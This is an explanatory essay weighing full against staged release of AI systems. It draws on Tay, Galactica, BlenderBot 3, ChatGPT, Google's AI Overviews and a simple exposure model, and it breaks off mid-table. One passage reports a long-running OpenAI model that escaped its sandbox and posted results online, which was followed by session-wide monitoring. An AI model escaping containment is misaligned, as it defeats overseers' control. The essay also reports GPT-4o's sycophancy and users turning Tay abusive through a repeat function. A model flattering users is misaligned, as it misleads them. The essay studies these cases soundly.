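# Finding AI failures by releasing to everyone: how fast the public finds faults, and who is harmed first

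## The argument for letting the public find the faults

The public regularly finds faults in AI systems that developers' tests missed, sometimes within hours of release. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, was posting abuse within a day. In November 2022, Meta took down its public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Users have got past the safeguards of many later models on launch day. Some developers conclude that the quickest way to make a sound product is to let everyone use it, because outsiders find faults that no laboratory or limited trial would. Others in the industry, sometimes at the same companies, think that a small first audience would find nearly as many faults and that far fewer people would be harmed.

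### Terms

A *full release* makes a system available to the whole intended public at once. Google did this in May 2024 when it brought AI Overviews, the automatic summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States. In a *staged release*, a small group gets the system first, and the developer widens access if nothing goes wrong. Microsoft began this way in February 2023, offering selected people a limited preview of the new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of the text generator GPT-2, uses "Staged release" as a heading, but there the term meant releasing larger and larger versions of the model, not widening the group of users as it does in the dispute over public fault-finding.

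A *fault* is a lasting property of a system that makes it behave wrongly under some conditions. AI Overviews, for example, could repeat satire as fact on topics with few serious web pages. An *occurrence* is one interaction in which a fault causes wrong behavior, such as one person asking how many rocks to eat and getting an answer based on a joke article. A fault can go months without an occurrence and then cause thousands in an afternoon, even if nobody has changed the system.

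*Recognition* is the moment when someone able to act understands that occurrences point to a fault. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its model GPT-4o markedly more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), recognition came on the Sunday, two days after the rollout finished. The *repair lag* is the time between recognition and an effective repair or withdrawal. Here it was about two days, because OpenAI began restoring the previous version on the Monday and needed around 24 hours to finish.

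In *red-teaming*, invited testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. For example, a company might ask biologists to try to get dangerous laboratory instructions out of a chatbot before launch. In an *A/B test*, a small random share of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the developer compares the two groups. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings this way before it gives a ChatGPT update to everyone. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, such as telling a chatbot to play a character who has no rules.

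### What developers have said

Two days after launching its chatbot Tay, Microsoft issued a statement by Peter Lee, its head of research (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee apologised and accepted full responsibility for not having foreseen the attack on it. He argued that nobody can predict every way people will misuse such a system without learning from mistakes, and that developers have to improve their systems by repeated trials "with many people and often in public forums". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, holds a copy.

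Seven years later the company made the same argument about Bing. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a report on the first week of the preview, Microsoft's Bing team wrote that it had to build the product in the open because "this can't be done solely in the lab". The team had just learned that chats of 15 or more questions could push the chatbot into an unintended tone, and that people were using the chatbot for entertainment, which the team had not fully foreseen.

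Google made this argument after its AI Overviews were mocked in May 2024. It said that before launch it had done red-teaming, evaluations on samples of typical queries, and tests on a proportion of real search traffic, but that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Google said its tests had missed the question about eating rocks because practically no one had typed it before the screenshots spread. A sample of typical queries leaves out unusual ones by design, so testers who work from such a sample will not find them however long they test.

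OpenAI has made learning from use a general doctrine, which it calls iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it wrote that it wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience of running them in the real world. It defended the doctrine most fully in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company had once expected artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all intellectual work at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. If that were so, today's systems would teach little about artificial general intelligence, and it would be sensible to treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI says this is why it at first withheld GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so that experience with one helps to make the next one safe, and it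 concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Iterative deployment is easy to confuse with full release. It concerns successive models, and a developer who follows it still has to decide whether to release each one to everybody on the first day. OpenAI's doctrine allows for limiting a risky model to trusted users or a constrained setting. Some of the reasons behind the doctrine, such as giving society time to adapt, are unrelated to finding faults.

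OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) applies the doctrine to a model that can work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI's staff had been using under monitoring. The model once found a hole in the sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted its results on a public website. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that testing before deployment remains essential, but that "deployment reveals behaviors" the tests miss. "Deployment" here meant use by a limited group inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) follows the same sequence, covering research first, then internal deployment, then external deployment.

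### The four premises

None of these statements contains a complete case for full release. Each supplies a part, and the parts fit together as follows.

1. Some faults appear only when many varied people use a system.
2. A full release brings those faults out sooner than a staged release does.
3. Once a fault has come out, the developer soon recognises and repairs it.
4. The harm done in the meantime is small or can be undone.

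Therefore a full release beats a staged one.

The first premise, and the one developers state most often, is that testing cannot fully reproduce the conditions of real use. A fault appears only when something triggers it, and testers can try only the triggers they think of or happen to sample. Ordinary people bring odd questions, two-hour conversations, unfamiliar purposes and sometimes malice. OpenAI wrote of its long-running model that test conditions will never perfectly match those of actual use. Lee's remark on Tay added that part of the difficulty is social, because a system that responds to people, good and bad, will show some of its behaviour only when it interacts with them.

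The second premise could be true because of how many people use the product or who they are. More users produce more interactions in a day, so a rare trigger turns up earlier. A public launch also draws journalists, hobbyists and pranksters who set out to break the product, and a small preview may have few of them. In 2024, Google noticed nonsensical new searches that seemed to be aimed at producing errors. If the crowd finds faults because it is hostile, and not merely because it is large, there is a stronger reason to doubt that a small trial could replace a public launch.

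The third premise requires people to notice a fault and tell someone who can act, and it requires that person to have a remedy. Publicity helps people notice faults, because screenshots of ridiculous answers spread quickly. A remedy is easiest when the developer runs the system on its own servers and can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. Microsoft spoke of daily fixes to Bing. Google reported more than a dozen technical improvements within weeks of launching AI Overviews, including limits on satirical content and on the use of forum posts in answers where they could mislead. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can issue a better version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

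For the fourth premise, Google reported that it had found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. The figure covers harmful or obscene material but not answers that were merely wrong, and because it counts distinct queries, it does not measure how many people saw a bad answer. Still, it is the right kind of evidence for the premise, except for the second half, that harm can be undone, which requires evidence of what people did after they read the answer.

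### The case for staging

Those who prefer a staged release accept that laboratories miss faults. They claim that a small share of real users will find most of the faults a full release would reveal, while far fewer people encounter them. Engineers have worked this out in most detail for ordinary software. In *Canarying Releases*, the engineers who keep Google's services running describe canarying, a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a new version, which they evaluate before deciding whether to continue. They agree that some defects will stay hidden until the new version receives real traffic, and conclude that it should receive only some of that traffic at first.

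In the engineers' worked example, a new version of a web service fails on 20% of requests. If every user gets it, 20% of all requests fail. If only 5% of the traffic goes to it, 1% of all requests fail (20% of 5%). The engineers assume that finding the defect and going back to the old version take about as long either way, so the harm falls in proportion to the traffic exposed. They call the model very simple and say it has clear flaws, including the assumption that load is uniform.

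Staging a release may even make a fault easier to see. When 5% of users have the new version, the other 95% serve as a comparison. The defect barely shows in the overall error rate, but it stands out once engineers split the figures by version. After a full release, nobody is left on the old version, so the developer can only compare the present with the past, and anything else that changed in between will distort the comparison.

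The developer can also release the system to larger and larger groups, so that common faults appear while few people are exposed, and rarer ones appear later, after the common ones have been fixed. The engineers write that the first group need not be very large to detect the most serious problems. Waze, which makes a traffic navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*. The estimate is for conventional software, and Davidovich and Chamley worked at Waze and Google Cloud.

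How well staged release carries over to AI depends on several conditions. The first group has to resemble the eventual public, and the trial has to last long enough to cover the variety of what people ask, which for a chatbot is enormous. The developer also has to measure something that the fault changes. A failing web server returns an error code, but a chatbot that flatters its user returns a fluent reply and may get a thumbs-up, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. An advocate of staging can answer that developers should therefore improve their measurements and ask early users more questions, since the same gaps in measurement would also delay recognition of the fault after a full release.

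OpenAI's account of its long-running model partly supports this side. The company credited the limits and the monitoring, not the number of users, with letting it find the problems and pause. Miles Brundage, formerly its head of policy research, has objected to the doctrine on different grounds. According to Fortune (2025), he accused OpenAI of rewriting its own history in the 2025 statement and argued that the statement tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint is more about the burden of proof than the size of the first audience, but the two are connected, because a developer that must show a system to be reasonably safe before widening access needs a stage at which to gather the evidence.

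### Which premises the argument needs

The first premise is the claim developers make most often, but it helps least in choosing between releasing to everyone at once and releasing in stages. A staged release that goes well also ends with everybody having the system, so a fault that appears only when the entire public uses it will still appear at the last stage. The premise is a reason not to rely on laboratory tests alone, and both sides already agree that those tests are not enough.

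The argument depends on the claim that a full release reveals faults sooner, because the four premises include no other advantage over staging. The size of the gain also matters. Finding a fault a month earlier could be worth a good deal, but finding it an hour earlier would rarely justify exposing everyone.

The argument also depends on faults being recognized and repaired quickly. Finding a fault earlier helps only if somebody acts on it, and slow repair after a full release leaves the largest possible number of people using a faulty system.

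The argument also needs some version of the claim about harm. Between a fault's discovery and its repair, a full release exposes everyone, while a staged release exposes only the early group, however quickly the fault was found. Up to a point, a stronger version of one claim can make up for a weaker version of the other. A moderately harmful fault is tolerable if it is repaired within minutes, and a trivial one can wait weeks. This no longer works when a single occurrence can do grave and permanent damage, because any repair comes too late for the first person to encounter the fault.

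## Tay and Galactica: finding a new fault and publicising a known one

Tay and Galactica both went offline within three days of launch, after users got them to produce absurd and sometimes hateful text. Tay is better evidence that a full release exposes faults sooner, because its users found a weakness that Microsoft had missed, while Galactica's users mostly publicised one that Meta's researchers had already described in print.

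### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that wrote in the style of an American teenager, on 23 March 2016. Anyone on Twitter could talk to it. A few hours later, somebody on 4chan, an anonymous message board known for trolling, posted a link to Tay's account and urged readers to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. According to a later history in the AI Incident Database, Tay tweeted more than 95,000 times in 16 hours, or about 100 times a minute. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* puts the number above 96,000. Tay signed off with "c u soon humans need sleep now", as Snopes (2016) recorded, and Microsoft took it offline. Staff spent hours deleting the worst posts, which included a call for genocide.

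Users got this output in two ways. The simpler way was a "repeat after me" function, which let a user dictate a tweet. A Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database attributes many of the worst posts to this function. In those cases, the user wrote the offensive words and Tay only repeated them to its audience.

Tay also composed offensive remarks itself. The Verge's report, in the AI Incident Database, gives examples from the first 15 hours. Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", but also wrote that it loved feminism. When users tweeted Caitlyn Jenner's former name at it, one reply called her a hero and another denied that she was a woman. Nobody had asked Tay to repeat either reply. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay first parroted its users and later generated such talk on its own. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this Tay picked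 up that day and how much came from the public data Microsoft built it on, which the company said it had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered".

Tay's repeat function was an ordinary design mistake that had little to do with machine learning, and Microsoft could have fixed it by removing the function. A model that composes abuse itself is harder to fix, because no single command is responsible and any filter has to recognise abuse in wording its makers have never seen.

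In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee wrote that before the launch the team had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive studies with varied groups of users, and stress-tested Tay under a range of conditions to make talking to it a positive experience. The team had prepared for many kinds of abuse, he wrote, but had made a critical oversight about this particular attack.

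### More users, or more hostile ones

Microsoft had also tried a different chatbot, XiaoIce, on far more people than any laboratory could. It had released XiaoIce in China in 2014, and by Lee's count some 40 million people were using it when Tay came out. According to a New York Times report quoted in Santa Clara University's comparison of the two chatbots, millions of young Chinese exchanged messages with XiaoIce every day, often after losing a job or having their heart broken. Lee presented Tay as a test of whether a similar chatbot would do as well in a very different culture. Motherboard pointed out that XiaoIce had never been subjected to the kind of abuse that Tay was, and Microsoft seemed to have overlooked how much abusive language there was on Twitter.

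The number of users does not seem to explain why this kind of fault was exposed in Tay after one day on Twitter but not in XiaoIce, which 40 million people had used over nearly two years. Microsoft blamed "a subset of people" for the attack on Tay, so the difference appears to have been that some of Tay's users were hostile. The comparison is loose, because XiaoIce was a separate system in another language and on other platforms, and it may not have had anything like Tay's repeat function. Still, it shows that a developer can learn very little from one chatbot's huge, friendly audience about how hostile users will treat the next chatbot.

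A company can get hostile testing without a full release by asking testers to be hostile. A few testers told to get something vile out of Tay would presumably have tried asking it to repeat something vile. A defender of full release could argue that pranksters went after Tay because its tweets were public and carried Microsoft's name, and that they would have had much less reason to bother with a closed trial. That may well be true of volunteers, which is why the testers would need instructions.

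The general risk of such an attack was familiar by March 2016, although its exact wording and timing were unpredictable and hindsight makes failures look more obvious than they were. The Washington Post's report on Tay linked to the paper's own history of earlier racist bots. A function that lets any stranger choose the words of a corporate account is also plainly risky, even to someone who doesn't know how a chatbot learns. Lee did not claim that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The case is good evidence that friendly testing is not enough, but it does little to show that only the whole public could have found the fault.

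On 30 March, a week after Tay's launch, Microsoft accidentally put the chatbot back online during testing. It posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, according to Fortune (2016). It also posted some drug-related tweets, and Microsoft soon made the account private. Five days earlier, Lee had promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. Whatever caused the repeated message, the public saw it because Microsoft was testing on a live account. Only a handful of engineers would have seen the same fault in a closed test.

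### Galactica's three days

Meta opened its Galactica demo on Tuesday 15 November 2022. The team behind it ran Papers with Code, a website Meta had bought in 2019 that links research papers to their software. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team trained the model on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 83% came from 48 million scientific papers, and most of the rest from computer code, reference works and databases. Other developers trained on huge, mostly unsorted collections of web pages, and the team wanted to know whether a smaller, carefully chosen collection would work. Their model beat larger ones on several scientific benchmarks.

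The website invited visitors to have the model write literature reviews, wiki articles and lecture notes. Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* quotes MIT Technology Review as reporting that scientists were sharing wrong and biased results within hours. Users got a wiki article about the history of bears in space. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) reports another about a fictional research paper called "The benefits of eating crushed glass". Others entered racist prompts and got racist text in an authoritative tone. AI Weirdness, a blog about machine-learning failures, asked for a citation for the first proven demonstration of room-temperature fusion, which has never happened. Galactica gave a date of 1939 and cited a nonexistent history of the laser.

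Requests like these are weaker evidence than their fame suggests, because a model that continues whatever text it receives will also continue a silly premise, and a person who asks about bears in space is unlikely to be misled by the answer. Scientists who asked about subjects they knew got more telling results. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, found that Galactica was wrong or biased every time but "sounded right and authoritative", and that it cited papers that did not exist. *Danger to science* (The Decoder, 2022) reports that Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, had Galactica write an encyclopedia entry about him and judged 85% of the content incorrect. Vice reported that Galactica invented papers under the names of real researchers, and that the demo filtered out entire categories of research.

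On Thursday 17 November, Papers with Code thanked people for trying the demo and announced that it had paused it. It said the models would stay available to researchers who wanted to study them, according to the statement reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). Pausing the demo did not change the model, and the largest version can still be downloaded from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

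### What Meta had already disclosed

The main complaint was that Galactica stated falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. Meta had disclosed this risk in the Galactica paper, where Taylor and colleagues also measured something close to it with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model answers truthfully. The largest Galactica model got 26% right, compared with 21% for OPT, an earlier and larger Meta model, but Taylor and colleagues described the score as still low in absolute terms. Under future work, they wrote that language models need a way to ensure that their output is correct, and that developing one was "critical for production applications".

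The model card, a standard summary of a model's uses and limits, was blunter. The copy in Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* describes the model as "often prone to hallucination", especially on less cited concepts, and says a high-quality academic training set does not prevent this. It also cautions against production use without safeguards. The demo carried the warning too, in a notice shown with every output, according to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*.

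Invented references were a partly known problem. Taylor and colleagues had reported that Galactica favoured popular papers when it cited, and that citation would need extra mechanisms before anyone used it in a product. But the demo was probably worse at citing than the paper implied. Ross Taylor, who led the project, later told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had raised the model's temperature to 0.7 for the demo. Temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is. The higher setting improved the general prose but made the citations less accurate.

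Meta's documents were reassuring about racist text. Taylor and colleagues reported that Galactica was "significantly less biased and toxic" than existing models. To measure toxicity, they had given it 5,000 prompts from a standard collection, generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens each, and scored them with an automatic classifier. This test measures how often the model drifts into abusive language within a sentence or so, but not how it responds when somebody asks for a whole wiki article defending a racist idea. Such an article may contain no abusive words. Users therefore did learn something here that Meta had not published. The team also seems not to have foreseen the trouble with the filter that hid whole fields of research. Taylor told Lambert that the demo's list of blocked words wrongly excluded inoffensive uses, which caused a backlash of its own.

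So the public did discover some things about Galactica, but finding them didn't require a large public. Someone who studied one of the blocked subjects would have hit the filter on their first query, and a single tester who asked for racist articles would have found that the model wrote them.

### Taylor, LeCun and the critics

Taylor gave a frank account a year after the launch, which Willison (2023) preserved. The team had eight people, about a tenth of the usual number for such a project. They had too much to do, "lost situational awareness", and put a base model in front of the public "without checks". A base model is one that has learned to continue text but has had no further training to follow instructions or to decline requests. Taylor wrote that the team had known what the criticisms would be and had assumed good faith, expecting that four disclaimers about hallucination would let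 people enjoy the model "warts and all". ("Without checks" sits oddly with the blocked-word list he later described to Lambert, and presumably refers to checks on the model's behaviour.)

The Galactica team released the demo partly to find out what scientists would ask. It wanted a realistic spread of questions for later training, and Taylor told Lambert that a public demo had seemed a quick way for a small group to catch up with OpenAI. Developers often justify releases by what they can learn from real use, but this release worked poorly for that purpose. By Taylor's account, journalists asked the model questions outside its field, and many visitors were malicious. A launch that attracts attackers gives a poor picture of what ordinary users would ask, even if it is good at bringing out failures.

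Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended Galactica throughout. He compared it to driver assistance in a car, where the driver remains responsible, and said it was a demo rather than a finished product. After the withdrawal he wrote that it was no longer possible "to have some fun by casually misusing it" and added, "Happy?" His argument has some force against the crushed-glass examples but less against Black's, because a researcher who wants help with an unfamiliar literature is least able to notice a false reference.

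Critics differed about what was wrong. Black feared that plausible text would slip into real submissions and that later papers would repeat the false citations, and he thought a warning about hallucination was not enough. Marcus predicted a huge increase in misinformation. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the whole approach. She argued that a language model has information about how words are distributed in its training text but none about truth. She and her colleague Chirag Shah had published a criticism of using language models as search engines eight months before Galactica appeared, and she called the outcome entirely predictable. Mark Riedl, of Georgia Tech, objected to the name, which recalls the all-knowing *Encyclopedia Galactica* of science fiction. The Algorithmic Bridge collected his remark with similar ones. Much of this criticism was about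 the gap between what Meta promised and the limitations it admitted in its small print.

Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, accepted part of that. She told VentureBeat (2023) that the gap between people's expectations and the state of the research had been too big, and that Meta had taken down the demo so that nobody would be misled into using it. The company had since learned to publish a guide to responsible use with its models. "If I was to do it today, we would just manage the release," she said. Three months after Galactica, Meta released its next language model, Llama, only to researchers who filled in a form, and the weights leaked onto 4chan about a week later. When somebody asked why Meta had restricted access, LeCun pointed to the vitriol over Galactica.

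The lessons Pineau lists are about presentation and access, and none concerns a fault in the model that Meta had been unaware of. There may have been other reasons for the withdrawal, because Taylor hinted to Lambert that the true story would astonish people and that he was not sure he could tell it.

### Discovery, publicity and cost

A public launch can have three effects that are easy to confuse. *Discovery* means the developer learns of a fault it did not know about. *Publicity* means users, journalists and competitors learn of a fault, whether or not the developer already knew. A launch can also put the developer under *pressure to act*, because it will lose reputation, customers or the goodwill of its own management if it does nothing about the fault.

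Only the discovery of a new fault supports the claim that a full release reveals faults sooner. Publicity and negative consequences for the developer support the later claim, that the developer recognises and repairs a fault soon after it comes out. Tay's release produced all three within a day, which is probably why the case looks so convincing. The people able to act on Galactica's main fault had measured it and written warnings about it before launch, so the release could not make them recognise it sooner. The launch did bring the fault to a very large audience, with negative consequences for Meta.

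This distinction may be too sharp, because a public outcry can make a team take seriously a limitation it already knew about. A team can know that its model hallucinates and still not grasp how bad the result looks to a scientist who reads a page of confident nonsense under a colleague's name. Taylor's phrase about lost situational awareness suggests something of the kind. But a small trial could have had the same effect, because the fault was so common that Black needed only a few questions to find it. If the team had asked twenty scientists to check ten of the demo's answers each in their own field, it would have learned the same thing within an afternoon, without a public outcry.

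Publicity may benefit people other than the developer. Pineau said that hallucinations surprised people in 2022 and would hardly have been news a year later, so Galactica perhaps taught some scientists to distrust fluent text. This is a reason to publicise known faults prominently, which does not require anyone to use the faulty system first.

### BlenderBot 3, which stayed online

Publicity about a fault does not reliably force a repair or a withdrawal. Meta withdrew Galactica but not BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it had launched on a public website three months earlier, on 5 August 2022. BlenderBot 3 was built on the OPT model and could search the internet, and adults in the United States could chat with it about anything. Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that within days it was repeating antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president.

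Meta's launch announcement had warned that the chatbot could still make rude or offensive comments, and Pineau referred to the warning when the stories appeared, according to Fortune (2022). She kept the demo running and wrote, in a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), that the offensive replies were painful to see but that public demos were important for building robust systems.

She also published the rates at which users had flagged the chatbot's messages. The company had collected 70,000 conversations, and a quarter of participants had given feedback, covering 260,000 messages. They had flagged 0.11% of those as inappropriate (fewer than 300 messages), 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. A figure of 0.16% for rude or inappropriate replies appears elsewhere in the same post.

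Ten months later, Xu, Ju and colleagues at Meta checked how reliable users' flags were. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), they analysed 227,000 conversations from the first three and a half months, with about 2.8 million messages from the chatbot. Three crowdworkers judged each message in a sample, and the majority decided.

| Share of BlenderBot 3's replies that were inappropriate | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
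|---|---|---|---|
| According to users' flags | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| According to paid raters | 1.1% | 0.59% | 2.4% |

The paid raters found about eleven times as many inappropriate replies as the users had flagged. Of the 2,272 replies that users had marked as inappropriate, the raters judged almost 46% to be good. The raters' figure implies roughly 30,000 inappropriate replies in the whole set, and users marked perhaps one in twenty-five of them as inappropriate. Most people who saw such a reply either did not mind it or did not bother to flag it.

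These data also bear on the question about numbers and hostility that arose with Tay. Xu and colleagues counted a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary. By this measure, about 30% of participants were testing the chatbot's limits or sending it abuse. Their conversations contained 29% of its replies but, if the raters' percentages hold across the whole set, more than 60% of the inappropriate ones. Replies were about four times as likely to be inappropriate in adversarial conversations as in standard ones. But about one in 170 replies in standard conversations was also inappropriate, so people could find the fault without attacking the chatbot if they had some patience and someone willing to judge the replies.

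BlenderBot 3 was safer to leave running than Tay because Meta saved its conversations for later training, with methods for discounting feedback that looked malicious, so a crowd could not teach the live chatbot to be abusive overnight. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) set out this plan from the start in the system's technical report, *BlenderBot 3*. Xu and colleagues described the resulting model in June 2023. Raters judged 94.4% of its replies to be good, compared with 85.3% for the original. The public contributed mostly training material, which took most of a year to turn into a better model.

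So Meta responded in opposite ways to two known faults within four months. BlenderBot 3 was a chatbot for research and entertainment, and users had to accept that it might say untrue or offensive things. Meta had promoted Galactica as a help to scientists, who care a great deal about whether a reference exists. The consequences of a fault seem to have depended at least as much on what Meta had promised as on how badly the model behaved.

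### ChatGPT, which had the same fault

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after the Galactica demo closed. Like Galactica, it produced confident, plausible answers that were false. OpenAI said so in its launch announcement and called the problem "challenging" to fix. Users quickly found examples but kept using it. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users after two months, according to VentureBeat, and 100 million weekly users a year after launch.

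With ChatGPT, the public rediscovered a fault that had already been disclosed and publicised it widely, but people gave it almost no weight when deciding whether to use the product again. OpenAI neither withdrew ChatGPT nor quickly fixed the fault. The outcry over Galactica therefore does not prove that exposing a fault to everyone gets it fixed, because the same fault was exposed even more widely in ChatGPT without that result.

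People disagree about why Galactica and ChatGPT were received so differently. Pineau maintained that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because it was trained on scientific text. Its TruthfulQA scores give that some support against OPT and BLOOM, another open model, but Taylor and colleagues published them before ChatGPT existed. Taylor doubted that a better model would have saved Galactica. He blamed Meta's reputation, which had suffered since the 2016 American election, and he thought ChatGPT owed much of its success to its chat format. Lambert, who interviewed him, also thinks the backlash was overblown, partly because there was no settled idea in 2022 of what a language model demo should look like. Both men are sympathetic to Galactica. The critics could answer that ChatGPT made no special promise about science, and that a fault does more damage in a tool for writing papers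 than in a general assistant. On any of these accounts, the damage came from the circumstances around the fault, and a developer who sets priorities by public reaction will hear most about the faults that make good stories.

### Why screenshots cannot give a rate

Google's AI Overviews come closer to a case of the public finding a new fault, since the company's tests had missed the question about eating rocks. The error arose because hardly anybody had written seriously about the subject, a gap Google calls a data void, and a geological software company had republished the joke article on its website. Another overview repeated a discussion forum's tip to keep cheese on pizza with glue. Google says it looked for patterns in such queries rather than repairing them one by one, so one odd example could lead engineers to a class of errors.

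But Google reported "a very large number of faked screenshots" among the real ones. Some appeared to show AI Overviews giving dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, which Google said never appeared. A developer that treated every viral image as a finding would have spent time on faults that did not exist, and a reader who did the same would have been misled about what advice the product gave.

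Google suggested that anyone who came across such a screenshot run the search themselves. That is sensible on the day the screenshot appears but works less well later, because Google was restricting the queries that triggered an overview, and a normal result after a repair does not prove that earlier results were normal. Only Google has the full record of what its system displayed, and it had a stake in whether the screenshots were real. An outside archive of queries and results, made at the time, would be better evidence than either the screenshots or Google's denial.

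Even an authentic screenshot shows only that an answer appeared at least once, not how often, because people share the funny or alarming answers and not the thousands of dull ones. Google's own figure of fewer than one policy violation in 7 million unique queries suggests that harmful or obscene answers were very rare, but it leaves out ordinary mistakes.

*Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, in The Decoder, describes a test of 4,326 searches that the AI start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times. The overviews were correct 85% of the time with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% of the time with Gemini 3. The 9% error rate is more than half a million times the rate Google gave, but the two figures are compatible because Google's covers policy violations rather than mistakes. The test also found a fault that people would be unlikely to share in screenshots. With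 Gemini 3, the linked sources failed to support 56% of the correct answers, up from 37% with Gemini 2, so readers were less able to check the answers even though more of them were correct.

Google rejected the study. A spokesperson said it had "serious holes", according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). The spokesperson said that Oumi had used one AI system to grade another, on an old benchmark known for its errors, and that the questions did not reflect what people really search for. The last point is a fair reason not to read 9% as the error rate for ordinary searches, because the questions came from SimpleQA, for which OpenAI had commissioned people to write factual questions. But Google could raise these objections only because the study had a known list of questions and a stated method of marking, which a collection of viral screenshots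 lacks.

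## How the number of users changes the time to discovery and the number harmed

A fault can go unseen in a large trial and still appear thousands of times a day on a popular service. Suppose testers hold 5,000 sessions with a chatbot without seeing a particular fault. If the fault occurs in a share *p* of sessions, the chance of *n* sessions without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* times *p* is about 3. After *n* sessions without the fault, then, the testers can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 5,000 sessions, that limit is about 0.06%.

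For 5,000 clean sessions, the limit is 3/5,000, or six in 10,000. On a service with 100 million interactions a day, a fault that common would occur 60,000 times a day. This is an upper limit based on the clean trial, and the true number may be zero. To lower the limit to 100 occurrences a day, the developer would need three million clean sessions.

Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that no patient suffered during a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. For a chatbot, the most important subgroup may be hostile users. If only 50 of the 5,000 sessions were hostile, the limit for hostile sessions is 3/50, or 6%, regardless of the results in the other 4,950.

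The rule covers one fault that testers know how to spot, and a number of sessions fixed in advance. Testers also worry about faults nobody has thought of, and they tend to keep testing until the results look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by putting an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure not yet seen. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it.

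A test of the method used about 5,000 recorded sessions between programmers and AI coding agents, in which a language model had found 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that fewer than one session in ten would reveal a new kind. That figure depends heavily on how finely failures are divided into kinds, and 538 is a fine division for a set with at most 1,033 failed sessions. Still, even after 3,000 sessions, a good deal remained undiscovered.

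### A simple model of exposure

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real product. It follows one fault and uses five quantities:

- *V* is the number of interactions a day when everybody has the system.
- *f* is the share of those interactions that the current stage exposes (1 for a full release).
- *p* is the chance that an interaction is an occurrence of the fault.
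- *d* is the chance that an occurrence leads to recognition by someone able to act.
- *L* is the repair lag in days.

Each day brings *fV* interactions. On average *pfV* of them are occurrences, and *dpfV* of those lead to recognition. The expected wait is therefore

time to recognition = 1 / (*d p f V*) days.

The expected number of occurrences up to and including the recognised one is 1/*d*. The share exposed does not appear in it. In the same way, it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six, whether the player throws once a minute or once a second. After recognition, people go on meeting the fault at the rate of *pfV* a day until the repair, so

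total occurrences = 1/*d* + *p f V L*.

Releasing to more people shortens the time to discovery but doesn't change how many times the fault is expected to occur before someone recognizes it. All the extra harm happens between recognition and repair. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) makes this point about ordinary software, noting that a bad feature released to everyone can affect many people even if the developer reverts it in time.

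Suppose *V* is 100 million, *d* is 0.01 and *L* is three days. The value 0.01 is a guess. BlenderBot 3's users flagged perhaps one in twenty-five of its inappropriate replies, and a flag still has to reach somebody who understands it. The table compares a rare fault, affecting one interaction in a million, with a common one, affecting one in a thousand.

| Fault and share exposed | Average time to recognition | Occurrences before recognition | Occurrences during repair | Total |
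|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, full release | 1 day | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Rare, 1% stage | 100 days | 100 | 3 | 103 |
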